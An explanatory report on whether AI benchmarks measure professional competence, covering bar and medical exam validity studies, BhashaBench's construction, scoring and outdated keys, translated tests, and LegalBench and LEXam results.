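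Even for people, the link between examination scores and professional work is hard to establish. Researchers need a good measure of the work, and they can observe only candidates who were allowed to practise. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, a Nevada study by Scott, Goggin and colleagues, addressed the first problem by having supervisors, peers and judges who knew the lawyers' work rate them on 26 skills, using five-point scales with examples of behaviour at each level. The study contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken the state's bar examination between 2014 and February 2020 and gained admission, and 524 took part. Participants could also rate themselves on five of the skills.

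Scott and colleagues compared the ratings with each lawyer's scores on the first attempt at the examination, adjusting for age, gender, race or ethnicity, time since the examination and survey wave. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were on the five-point scale for lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

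| Rater | Whole examination | Multiple-choice part |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Supervisors | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Peers | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The lawyers themselves | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For the whole examination, the differences were statistically significant for every group except peers. For the multiple-choice part, they were significant only for supervisors and self-ratings. Scott and colleagues consider the effects too small to matter in practice. Before any adjustment, the overall score explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, which corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.35, though still well above zero. The performance test, in which candidates carry out short legal tasks, did no better than the multiple-choice questions and explained at most 3% of the variation.

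The study probably understates the relationship. Everyone in it eventually passed the bar examination, so it has no data on people who never did. Most ratings fell between three and five, and the lawyers nominated their own raters. David Faigman, who co-wrote the study, had also long criticised the examination's format, according to UC Law SF, the law school he leads. On the other hand, 84 participants failed at their first attempt, and about half of them received average or better ratings.

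Scott and colleagues, however, cite a study by Kinsler of 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee, in which those who passed the bar exam on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. But discipline is a crude measure of competence, because only about 0.25% of US lawyers faced it in 2019 and it can result from poor communication as well as ignorance of the law.

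The Nevada results are compatible with Kane's view that a licensing examination checks for a minimum. He does not expect scores far above the pass mark to bring better work. If he is right, a model's rise from 80% to 90% on bar questions may mean little for the quality of its legal work, even if the examination keeps out people who know too little. Nevada has decided to rely less on a single examination. *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court approved a three-part licensing system in May 2025 that includes supervised work with clients.

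### Medical examination questions and patient records

The closest test of criterion validity for a professional benchmark comes from medicine. Alaa and colleagues examined MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they retrieved ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which that answer appeared in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models could reach that answer from the patient's record, without a list of options.

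The last column of the table gives a model's accuracy on patient records matched to examination questions it had answered correctly. If a right answer guaranteed a right decision about a similar patient, every figure in that column would be 100%.

| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Records matched to correct MedQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
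| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the records than on MedQA. When a model answered a MedQA question correctly, its chance of making a correct decision on the records was 1 to 14 percentage points higher than its overall accuracy on them. Llama 3 rose from sixth on MedQA to first on the records, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the figures in the table give a rank correlation of almost exactly zero.

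GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records, so its result is hard to interpret. Leaving it out barely changes the rank correlation, which is about 0.12 among the other six models. Six or seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do with patient records.

The comparison also changed several things at once. The records had no answer options and contained far more medical concepts than the examination questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment, which is a weakness in content validity. Two cases that lead to the same drug may require different knowledge, so some matches may have been poor. The experiment shows that examination scores and performance on records can diverge, but not which of these differences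 is responsible.

Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could run such comparisons themselves and publish only the results, which would keep patient data private. Law firms and banks could do the same with confidential files.

### How often developers check validity

Few benchmarks include such a comparison. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, even counting papers that only suggested their design captured what users wanted. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most lacked even basic evidence that their results generalise.

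The choice of questions is a further weakness. In 12.3% of cases, the developers used only datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues warn that examinations carry over features intended for human candidates. For example, a mathematics examination taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model copes with larger numbers. A finance examination whose bonds all have convenient prices could have the same problem.

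The review covered papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, so it may have missed benchmarks that specialists published elsewhere. Its classifications also involved judgement, and two people who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Measuring construct validity, and ranking models

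Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to put numbers on construct validity. He used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and everyday reasoning. His starting point was a latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores:

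x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of the model's underlying abilities, L specifies how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is error. If two tests measure the same ability, both should depend strongly on the same entry in f (convergent validity), and a test of something else should not (discriminant validity).

When Kearns fitted this model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tests, and it rose with the number of parameters in the language model. He concluded that the factor largely reflected size rather than a particular ability, so he built a version in which size influences the abilities and the scores follow an S-shaped curve. The largest factor in that version accounted for only 41%. But a version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same result, so the curve probably explains most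 of the drop.

The new method also predicted scores on questions it had not used with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns nevertheless presents the factors as valid estimates of ability, within the limits of these puzzles. None of the questions involved professional work, so even a clear success would not have tested the extrapolation premise.

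Kearns's data support a common defence of benchmarks, that an imperfect measure can still rank models. A firm choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, and if a test overstates the ability of both by the same amount, their order stays the same. Across the 19 sets of questions, the average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the model that does better on one set also does better on another in about 73% of pairs of models. After he removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.48, or about two pairs in three.

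Those figures come from models that range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, and models that differ so much are easy to rank. A firm usually chooses among a few strong models with similar scores. Even the way such models are accessed can change their ranking, as Wang and colleagues found on MMLU. The MedQA results show that a ranking can also disappear when models are tested on real cases instead of examination questions.

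A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. To check whether a contract law test ranks models correctly for contract review, someone has to grade reviews from several models. Those grades would also show whether any model meets the firm's standard.

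## BhashaBench: a test of law, finance and agriculture built from Indian examinations

BhashaBench V1 is a benchmark of 74,166 questions in English and Hindi from Indian examination papers. It has 24,365 questions on law, 19,433 on finance, 15,405 on agriculture and 14,963 on Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Its developers belong to BharatGen, a consortium that includes the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and also builds language models. In *BhashaBench V1* (2025), Devane, Nauman and colleagues report zero-shot scores for about 30 models and reproduce the prompts they used to extract the questions.

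### From examination papers to test items

The exam papers come from more than 40 kinds of examination held between 1995 and 2025. The law papers include the All India Bar Examination, which law graduates take to qualify for practice, preliminary tests for judges in several states, and law school entrance tests. The finance papers range from chartered accountancy examinations to recruitment tests for bank clerks and the admission test for the Indian Institutes of Management. The agriculture papers include tests for agricultural field officers at banks and for admission to university courses. Licences, clerical jobs and university places have different requirements, but a model gets a single score for all the exams in a field. The list also includes papers from "ICMAB", the usual abbreviation for the cost accountants' institute of Bangladesh, which has its own tax and company law.

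Most exam papers existed only as PDF files, so their text first had to be extracted with optical character recognition, which turns the image of a page into text. Devane and colleagues chose Surya because, in an earlier evaluation, its output had a similarity to the original text of 98.1% for English and 98.9% for Hindi. If 2% of characters are wrong, a 300-character question contains about six errors. Some of these are harmless, but a misread digit in an interest rate can make the answer key wrong.

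GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then turned the raw text into items. It had to find where each question began and ended, separate the options, and match the question with its answer key, which was sometimes in another document. When several questions shared a passage, it copied the passage into each one. In one sample item in the agriculture prompt, the candidate must calculate how much urea a farmer needs to apply 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare to wheat. The answer is 261 kg. The candidate has to know that urea is 46% nitrogen, because that figure isn't in the question.

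Some of the instructions to GPT-OSS-120B put completeness ahead of accuracy. For agriculture and finance, Devane and colleagues told it never to skip a question, to create placeholder options if the originals were missing or unreadable, and to use "pattern analysis" as a last resort if it found no marked answer. The law prompt let it skip incoherent questions, but also let it merge two options when a question had five. An item rebuilt this way can have a distractor or even a key that no examiner wrote. A key guessed by GPT-OSS-120B would also favour that model when Devane and colleagues later tested it on the benchmark, because it would tend to give the same answer again.

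Devane and colleagues then removed duplicates, questions with more than four options and questions that depended on an image, so the test excludes tasks such as recognising a leaf disease from a photograph. They used GPT-OSS-120B to label the roughly 30% of questions that had no topic, and to sort questions into easy, medium and hard. The difficulty labels are therefore based on a model's judgement, not on how many candidates got each question wrong. More than 90% of the final items are ordinary multiple choice. The rest, such as matching two columns or putting sentences in order, also offer four options.

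Finally, experts reviewed every item. Their guidelines required them to compare the answer key with the original exam paper, check that all options were present, and correct small recognition errors without changing numbers, dates or technical terms. This review is the main safeguard against invented options and keys. At one minute per item, reviewing all 74,166 items would take more than 1,200 hours.

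### What models scored in 2025

The table gives each model's zero-shot accuracy in per cent, with the English and Hindi scores in brackets. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Law | Agriculture | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.68 (80.15 / 68.60) | 72.70 (74.57 / 64.13) | 61.43 (63.72 / 56.27) |
| GPT-4o | 76.49 (78.83 / 71.02) | 73.50 (75.31 / 65.18) | 54.97 (57.27 / 49.82) |
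| gpt-oss-120b | 68.38 (70.72 / 62.94) | 69.41 (71.40 / 60.25) | 71.05 (74.11 / 64.16) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.47 (67.78 / 46.78) | 59.73 (62.93 / 45.01) | 61.48 (63.46 / 57.04) |
| gemma-2-27b, base | 60.99 (64.91 / 51.83) | 58.14 (59.84 / 50.38) | 45.77 (47.79 / 41.24) |
| gemma-2-27b, instruction-tuned | 48.10 (50.71 / 42.02) | 52.50 (54.95 / 41.24) | 39.95 (42.47 / 34.29) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.06 (40.69 / 35.24) | 44.73 (46.58 / 36.27) | 35.73 (37.11 / 32.61) |
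| Param-1 (BharatGen) | 35.17 (36.15 / 32.89) | 32.18 (33.10 / 27.97) | 31.42 (32.24 / 29.56) |

After correction for guessing, GPT-4o's scores are 0.69 in law, 0.65 in agriculture and 0.40 in finance. In Ayurveda it answered 59.74% of questions correctly, or 0.46 after the same correction.

All eight models did better in English than in Hindi, but language may not be the only reason. The law part has 17,047 English questions and 7,318 Hindi ones, so most of the English questions cannot have a Hindi counterpart. If the Hindi questions come from harder papers, or from papers with more state law, even a perfectly bilingual candidate would score lower in Hindi. A fair comparison would use the same questions in both languages.

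Which fields models do best in also depends on the questions a benchmark contains. Verma, Khan and colleagues found in *MILU* (2024), a benchmark in 11 Indian languages, that models did worse in law and governance than in science and technology, but law is GPT-4o's best field on BhashaBench.

Some differences between topics rest on very few questions. Devane and colleagues list human rights among the areas where models are notably weak, but the benchmark has only 19 questions on human rights and social justice. GPT-4o got 13 of them right, or 68%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. It would have needed two more correct answers to exceed its average for law.

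These scores date from 2025, when several of the models were already old, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The dataset page for the finance part, BharatGen's *BhashaBench Finance*, summarises results for more than 40 models, and BharatGen invites developers to submit more on its project page. But many developers report results on other tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that no Indian-language benchmark has become a common standard among the country's main developers. Sarvam AI, for example, reports results on MILU and IndiVibe. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares newer open models, including Gemma 4 31B, on a separate suite.

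BharatGen has used the benchmark to test its own models. *AyurParam* (2025) reports that a 2.9-billion-parameter model BharatGen trained for Ayurveda scored highest among models of similar size on the Ayurveda part. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, since BharatGen made both the model and the questions.

### How much of a difference is due to the scoring

Devane and colleagues report that open models were scored by log-likelihood, while closed and very large models wrote their answers through an API. The table therefore mixes two methods that can give the same model very different scores.

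The base version of gemma-2-27b, which has had only its initial training on text, scored 61% in law. The instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow instructions and reply to users, scored 48%. Log-likelihood scoring may explain the gap, since the further training is unlikely to have erased so much knowledge of Indian law. Devane and colleagues used the default settings of the LM Evaluation Harness, which present a question as plain text instead of in the chat format that tuned models are trained to use. The probabilities a tuned model then assigns to the options may be a poor guide to the answer it would have written.

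The effect varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B's law score rose from 38% to 45% after instruction tuning. Devane and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of nine models, and the base version did better in law for six of them. Readers therefore cannot correct the tuned models' scores by adding a fixed number of points. Having both versions of Gemma write their answers would show whether the tuned version really has less knowledge.

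The two gpt-oss models differ even more, with gpt-oss-120b leading gpt-oss-20b by 35 points in finance. Devane and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale, but the smaller model's score is suspiciously low. It got 30% right in the category "Mathematics for Finance", barely above chance, although OpenAI built it to reason through such problems. In law it scored 15 points below gemma-2-9b, a smaller and older model that doesn't reason before answering. Log-likelihood scoring would have prevented gpt-oss-20b from calculating before it answered.

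It is less clear how Devane and colleagues scored gpt-oss-120b. They say that, in general, they scored open models by log-likelihood and tested large models through the API, but gpt-oss-120b is both open and large. The appendix names only GPT-4o as an example of a model tested through an API. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. It is reasonable to infer that gpt-oss-120b wrote its answers, because getting 76% of the mathematics questions right would be remarkable without any working, but this inference rests on the score itself. If both gpt-oss models were scored by log-likelihood, something other than the scoring method would have to explain the 35 points.

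Written answers do not guarantee equal conditions either. The API prompt required models to reply with only the letter. Reasoning models could still calculate first, but GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning phase, had to choose without writing any working. This may explain part of gpt-oss-120b's 16-point lead over GPT-4o in finance. Devane and colleagues instead suggest that gpt-oss-120b's training favours mathematics. Both explanations may be true, and retesting GPT-4o with working allowed would help to separate them.

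### How much of the finance test is finance

The largest category in the finance part is "Problem Solving", with 5,686 questions, followed by "Mathematics for Finance", with 4,845. Together they make up 54% of the 19,433 questions. Accounting has 773 questions, financial markets 47 and insurance 42. The table compares two models on some of the categories.

| Category | Questions | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
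|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 5,686 | 42.65% | 64.14% |
| Mathematics for finance | 4,845 | 41.28% | 76.16% |
| Banking services | 1,171 | 68.57% | 67.29% |
| Corporate finance and investment | 910 | 61.43% | 73.63% |
| Accounting | 773 | 49.55% | 73.61% |
| Financial markets | 47 | 72.34% | 59.57% |

The finance questions probably include so much mathematics because of the exams they come from. Recruitment tests for Indian banks and admission tests for business schools examine general numerical and reasoning ability. The sample question in the finance prompt, from a section called "Quantitative Aptitude", requires calculating the compound interest on 10,000 rupees at 8% for two years. Many school leavers, not only bank clerks, should be able to work that out. The category names don't show how many of the 10,531 questions are this general, and some may require real knowledge of finance.

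Without the two biggest categories, GPT-4o's finance score would rise from 55% to about 70%, while gpt-oss-120b's would rise only from 71% to 73%. Most of GPT-4o's apparent weakness in finance therefore comes from having to answer calculation and reasoning questions with a single letter. Even the remaining questions are not all about finance, since they include 946 on language and communication and 539 on general knowledge.

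Among the categories that require financial knowledge, the two models score almost the same in banking services, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 24 points in accounting, where answers often depend on a calculation. An employer who wanted a model to explain banking products would learn more from the scores on the 1,171 banking services questions than from the overall finance score.

Law and agriculture have much less of this material. "General Academic Subjects" account for 7% of the law questions, and general knowledge and reasoning for 4% of the agriculture questions. Coverage within the two fields is still uneven, with civil litigation and procedure supplying 29% of the law questions and agronomy, the science of growing field crops, 33% of the agriculture questions. Only 319 agriculture questions, about 2%, fall into the four categories on livestock, dairy and poultry, veterinary science and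 fisheries. A model that got all of them wrong would lose only about two percentage points, so its overall score is almost useless for judging how well it could advise people who keep buffalo or farm fish.

### Answer keys that go out of date

An examination's answer key can become wrong within a few years if the law changes. On 1 July 2024, India replaced the Indian Penal Code of 1860 with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita. New statutes on criminal procedure and evidence took effect the same day.

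Suppose an old paper asks which section prescribes the punishment for murder, and the keyed answer is section 302. That was correct under the Penal Code, but in the new code the punishment for murder is in section 103, and section 302 covers words intended to wound religious feelings. If the question names the Penal Code, the keyed answer is still correct, and that code still governs offences committed before July 2024. If the question doesn't name a code, the keyed answer is now wrong for new offences, and the correct section may not be among the options.

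Many BhashaBench questions could have outdated answer keys. The criminal law category alone contains 2,769 questions, or 11% of the law part. The bar examination papers date from 2009 to 2021, and the most recent paper for judges is from 2023. Devane and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B five statutes as examples to help it correct recognition errors. Three of those statutes, the Penal Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Evidence Act, have since been replaced. Many questions concern principles that the new statutes kept, so only a review by Indian lawyers could establish how many keys are wrong today.

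The expert check might not catch such keys. Reviewers compared each key with the original paper and had instructions to preserve dates and technical terms. Under the legal guidelines, they also had to make sure that statutes were "precise and jurisdictionally correct", but a reference to the Penal Code in a 2015 paper meets that standard if the reviewer applies the law of 2015.

Outdated answer keys can distort comparisons between models. The original version of GPT-4o had training data up to October 2023, so its knowledge of Indian criminal law was about as old as the examination papers. A newer model may lose marks for applying the current code, and a model that would cite repealed sections to a client could get a high score.

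Finance and agriculture have the same problem. India's parliament passed a new income tax statute in 2025 to replace the one from 1961, and the government sets new minimum support prices for crops every year. Devane and colleagues recorded the year of each exam paper, so evaluators could add the date to each question, as in "Under the law in force in March 2015", and report scores on old and recent papers separately. A dated question would still test knowledge of old law, but it would have a correct answer. Before the scores could support a claim about present-day competence, lawyers would have to update the answer keys or remove the affected questions.

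### Do translated questions measure the same thing?

Devane and colleagues acknowledge that English and Hindi cover only part of a country with 22 official languages. A later dataset, BhashaBench-Multi, covers the same four fields in many more languages. The listing on the Indian government's data platform, AIKosh's *BhashaBench-Multi*, describes it as covering 22 Indian languages plus English, but its tags include only 21 Indian languages and omit Santali. Another tag is "translation", so many of the items are probably translations of the original questions, particularly in languages such as Bodo and Dogri, which have few professional examinations.

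Translation can change what a question tests, even when every sentence is fluent. In contract law, "consideration" is what one party gives in return for the other's promise. If a translator uses the everyday word for thinking something over, a question about consideration becomes meaningless. Indian criminal law distinguishes murder from the wider offence of culpable homicide. If a translator uses the ordinary word for killing for both, two answer options become identical, and a candidate who knows the law can't choose between them.

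Translation makes some questions invalid. The finance part of BhashaBench V1 has 946 questions on language and communication and 708 that ask candidates to put something in order. A question about an English synonym no longer tests English vocabulary once it is in Tamil, and the parts of an English sentence may have a different natural order in Tamil. If BhashaBench-Multi includes such items, a low score could result from the translation rather than the model.

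In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a translated benchmark can replace one written in the local language. They gave 29 models machine translations of MMLU in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian and tests originally written in those languages, then compared the models' rankings in seven pairs of tests.

Agreement was strongest where the two tests covered similar material. The Swedish test Skolprov, which combines questions from university entrance and health profession examinations, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the translated MMLU, meaning that about 19 out of 20 pairs of models came in the same order on both. For SwedishFacts, a test of knowledge about Sweden, the correlation was 0.51, or about three pairs out of four.

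Since strong models tend to do well on any test, Thellmann and colleagues also predicted each model's score on the local test in two ways:

local score ~ size + language proficiency

local score ~ size + language proficiency + translated MMLU score

Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and language proficiency is the model's score on a reading test in the same language. If the second prediction is better than the first, the translated test contains information that size and language proficiency do not. For Skolprov, adding the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For SwedishFacts, it made no significant difference (p = 0.242). Across the seven pairs, Thellmann and colleagues found four clear improvements, two uncertain ones and one without a significant effect.

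SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended questions, which may partly explain its result. Two Danish and Norwegian tests with mostly local content had higher rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.85, which suggests that local content alone doesn't make a translated test useless. But the Danish citizenship test was one of the two uncertain cases.

The study included no Indian languages, and BhashaBench-Multi has an advantage over a translated MMLU because its questions come from Indian examinations. The Constitution of India applies in both Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, so a good Tamil translation of a question on constitutional law can serve a Tamil-speaking lawyer. Agriculture is more local. A Tamil translation of a question about sowing wheat in Uttar Pradesh still tests knowledge of farming there, not whether a model can advise a Tamil-speaking rice grower in the Kaveri delta.

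BharatGen could check the translations by having bilingual lawyers, accountants and agronomists answer a sample of questions in both languages. If experts answer the English version correctly but get the translated version wrong, the translation is at fault. BharatGen could also compare models' scores on the translated questions with their scores on examinations originally written in the same language, as Thellmann and colleagues did in northern Europe. For the larger languages, state recruitment and university entrance papers would be a natural source of such examinations.

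## Legal knowledge: from short classification tasks to law school examinations

American law students learn to analyse a dispute in four steps, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with a lawsuit against an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is which state is its principal place of business, since this affects whether a federal court can hear the case. The rule, from the 2010 Supreme Court decision *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. Applying the rule means noticing that the chief executive and the board work in California. The conclusion is that California is the principal place of business.

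A lawyer can make a mistake at any step. For example, a lawyer who does not know the *Hertz* decision may choose Texas because most of the sales are there. Even a lawyer who knows the decision may overlook where the board works.

### The 162 tasks of LegalBench

LegalBench, which Guha and colleagues built, tests the steps of IRAC separately. It also tests two skills that do not fit neatly into IRAC: interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments. Some tasks adapt existing datasets, and others use data that legal scholars had coded for their own research but never released. Lawyers and academics wrote the rest for the benchmark. Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, the project's website, reports 40 contributors. Tasks have at least 50 questions each and 563 on average.

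The last column of the table gives GPT-4's average score in 2023, in per cent.

| Type | Tasks | Example | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question about welfare benefits? | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | What must a group show before it can sue as a class? | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Which body of law governs the sale of a bicycle? | 89.9 |
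| Rule-application | the same 12 | Explain why that body of law governs the sale. | 82.2 for correctness, 79.7 for analysis |
| Interpretation | 118 | Does this clause let one party audit the other's books? | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? | 79.4 |

Interpretation tasks make up 73% of the benchmark, and their prompts contain the text that the model has to interpret. The five rule-recall tasks test legal knowledge most directly, but they make up only 3% of the benchmark. GPT-4 did worst on them. If every task counts equally, a model could get all the rule-recall questions wrong and lose only about three points.

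### A rule to recall and a rule to apply

To answer one rule-recall question, a model has to list the four requirements that a group must meet before a US federal court lets it sue as a class. The answer key is "Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy". Suppose a bank has charged 5,000 customers the same unlawful fee. The customers are too many to join one ordinary lawsuit (numerosity), and they all raise the question of whether the fee was lawful (commonality). The customer who sues for the group paid the same fee as the others (typicality), and she has no interests that conflict with theirs (adequacy). A model can answer correctly by listing the four words, even if it could not recognise the requirements in a case like this one.

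A rule-application question requires the model to apply a legal rule to specific facts. In one example, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000 over legal malpractice, and the model must decide whether a federal court can hear the case on the ground that the parties come from different states. The rule requires that the parties be citizens of different states and that the amount in dispute exceed $75,000. Sophia and Ava meet the first condition, but $34,000 is too little, so the answer is no.

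GPT-3.5 also answered no, but its explanation was that the parties were "not diverse because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", which is the opposite of the rule. The answer would get full marks for its conclusion but not for its application of the rule, a mistake that a multiple-choice test would not have revealed.

To catch such errors, someone with legal training read the explanations and marked them for correctness and analysis. An explanation is correct if it contains no errors of law, fact, logic or arithmetic. It contains analysis if it states the inferences that lead to the conclusion. For a contract to sell a bicycle, the explanation "The Uniform Commercial Code governs this contract because it governs goods" is correct but lacks analysis, because it doesn't state that a bicycle is a good.

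Guha and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 knew the rules it had to apply. They gave it two zero-shot prompts, one that only named the rule and one that also described it. On some tasks, including the choice between the Uniform Commercial Code and the common law, the description raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that the model did not know the rule well enough. On others it made no difference or lowered accuracy. When a prompt states the rule, the score is therefore poor evidence that the model could have supplied the rule itself.

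### What a score near 88% means

Vals AI's *LegalBench* table of 13 October 2026 covers 151 models. The top three are Claude Fable 5 with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The tenth model has 86.97%, and 26 models score at least 85%. According to *Benchmarks for Industry*, an article about the company's early results, Claude 3 Opus led 15 models in April 2024 with 77.7%. The November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro already scores 87.03%, so most of the progress since April 2024 came before the end of 2025.

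It is unclear whether these scores are zero-shot, because Vals AI does not say which prompts it uses. In its table, many models without a reasoning phase use 750 to 820 tokens per question, which either solved examples or long contract clauses could explain. Guha and colleagues used between zero and eight solved examples per task, depending on how much data there was and how long the texts were, so their averages mix zero-shot and few-shot results.

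Vals AI also does not say how it weights the tasks. The weighting matters because 112 of the 162 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing earns about half the marks on them. If every task had two equally common answers, the score of 88.56% would become 0.77 after correction for guessing.

One possible reason the best models have stopped just below 90% is that the remaining questions are hard. In 2023 GPT-4 averaged only 47.8% on tasks about merger agreements. It also struggled with some questions about hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party introduces to prove that what it says is true. GPT-4 recognised 97% of ordinary examples of hearsay, but when a party introduced the statement for another purpose, so that it wasn't hearsay, GPT-4 was right only 45% of the time. This serious weakness isn't visible in its average accuracy of about 83% over all 94 hearsay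 questions.

Some answers in the answer keys may be wrong. If 8% were, a lawyer who answered every question correctly would score 92%, and the best model would be less than four points behind. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) explain why such mistakes are hard to find in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, a draft handbook chapter. Lawyers can charge more than $1,000 an hour, so developers often cannot afford to have several of them answer each question.

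Other questions may have more than one defensible answer. Vals AI gives the example "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers how a defendant learns of a new lawsuit. One model named Rule 5, which covers later documents in the case, and mentioned Rule 4 only as an additional source, so its answer counted as wrong. Vals AI calls the question tricky because it does not specify the kind of notice, a detail a lawyer would probably ask for.

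To separate these explanations, researchers could collect the questions on which all the leading models give the same answer and the key marks it wrong, then have several lawyers answer them without seeing the key. Vals AI doesn't estimate how many keys are wrong or disputable, so readers can't tell from its table how many of the missing 11 points are due to model errors.

Scores can also be too high. The questions are public, and Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *There is no free benchmark* that developers may train on public test data, intentionally or not. They also describe a company that advertised accuracy above 94% at recognising when one court decision explicitly overrules another. This task is so easy that programs that only count words score almost perfectly. LegalBench includes a task of the same kind.

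Guha and colleagues acknowledged several limits in 2023. The benchmark includes only tasks whose answers they considered objectively correct, so it leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers differ. It is entirely in English and focuses heavily on American law and contracts. Most texts are short because the models available when the project began could process only a few pages at a time. No task requires a model to take one set of facts through all four steps, as a law student does in an examination.

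### LEXam: law examinations from Zurich

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap with 340 examinations from 116 courses at the University of Zurich, held between 2016 and 2023. It has 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, all in German or English. For the open questions, professors wrote model answers of about 250 words on average.

The original examinations contained only 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions. Fan and colleagues turned these into 4,696 items by recombining their statements. An invented item shows the format:

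> A farmer offers in writing to sell his tractor to a neighbour and promises to keep the offer open until Friday. She gives nothing in return. On Wednesday he tells her that he is withdrawing the offer. Swiss law applies. Which statements are correct?
>
> i. The farmer cannot withdraw the offer before Friday.
>
> ii. The promise would bind the farmer only if the neighbour had given something in return.
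>
> iii. The neighbour can still conclude the contract by accepting on Thursday.
>
> A. Only i   B. i and iii   C. Only ii   D. None

The answer is B, because under Swiss law someone who sets a deadline for acceptance is bound by the offer until then. A candidate who is sure about statement ii but unsure about iii can rule out C but must still choose among the rest. Because many items share statements, the true sampling error is probably larger than the published standard errors of 1 to 1.6 points.

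LEXam is a zero-shot test with chain of thought. Its prompts contain no solved examples. For multiple choice, they include the course name and instructions to assume Swiss law unless the question specifies otherwise, and to reason from the facts and the issue through the rule to its application.

| Model | Open questions | 4 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 | 58.0 | |
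| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3 | 28.2 | 26.1 |
| Phi-4 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | | | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 52.4 |

The multiple-choice columns give the percentage of correct answers. The figures for open questions measure how closely an answer matches the professor's, on a scale from 0 to 100, so GPT-5 did not necessarily do better on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones. After correction for guessing, Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.04 with four options and 0.21 with 16, which is odd because 16 options should be harder. Perhaps the evaluators' program could not read many of its replies in the four-option test.

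### The same questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options

Fan and colleagues also gave seven models 385 questions on Swiss law, each in four versions with the same stem and five statements but a different number of options. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models in per cent.

| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
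| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Gemini's accuracy fell by almost half. Fan and colleagues take the decline as a sign that models rely on guessing and misleading clues, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may overstate models' abilities.

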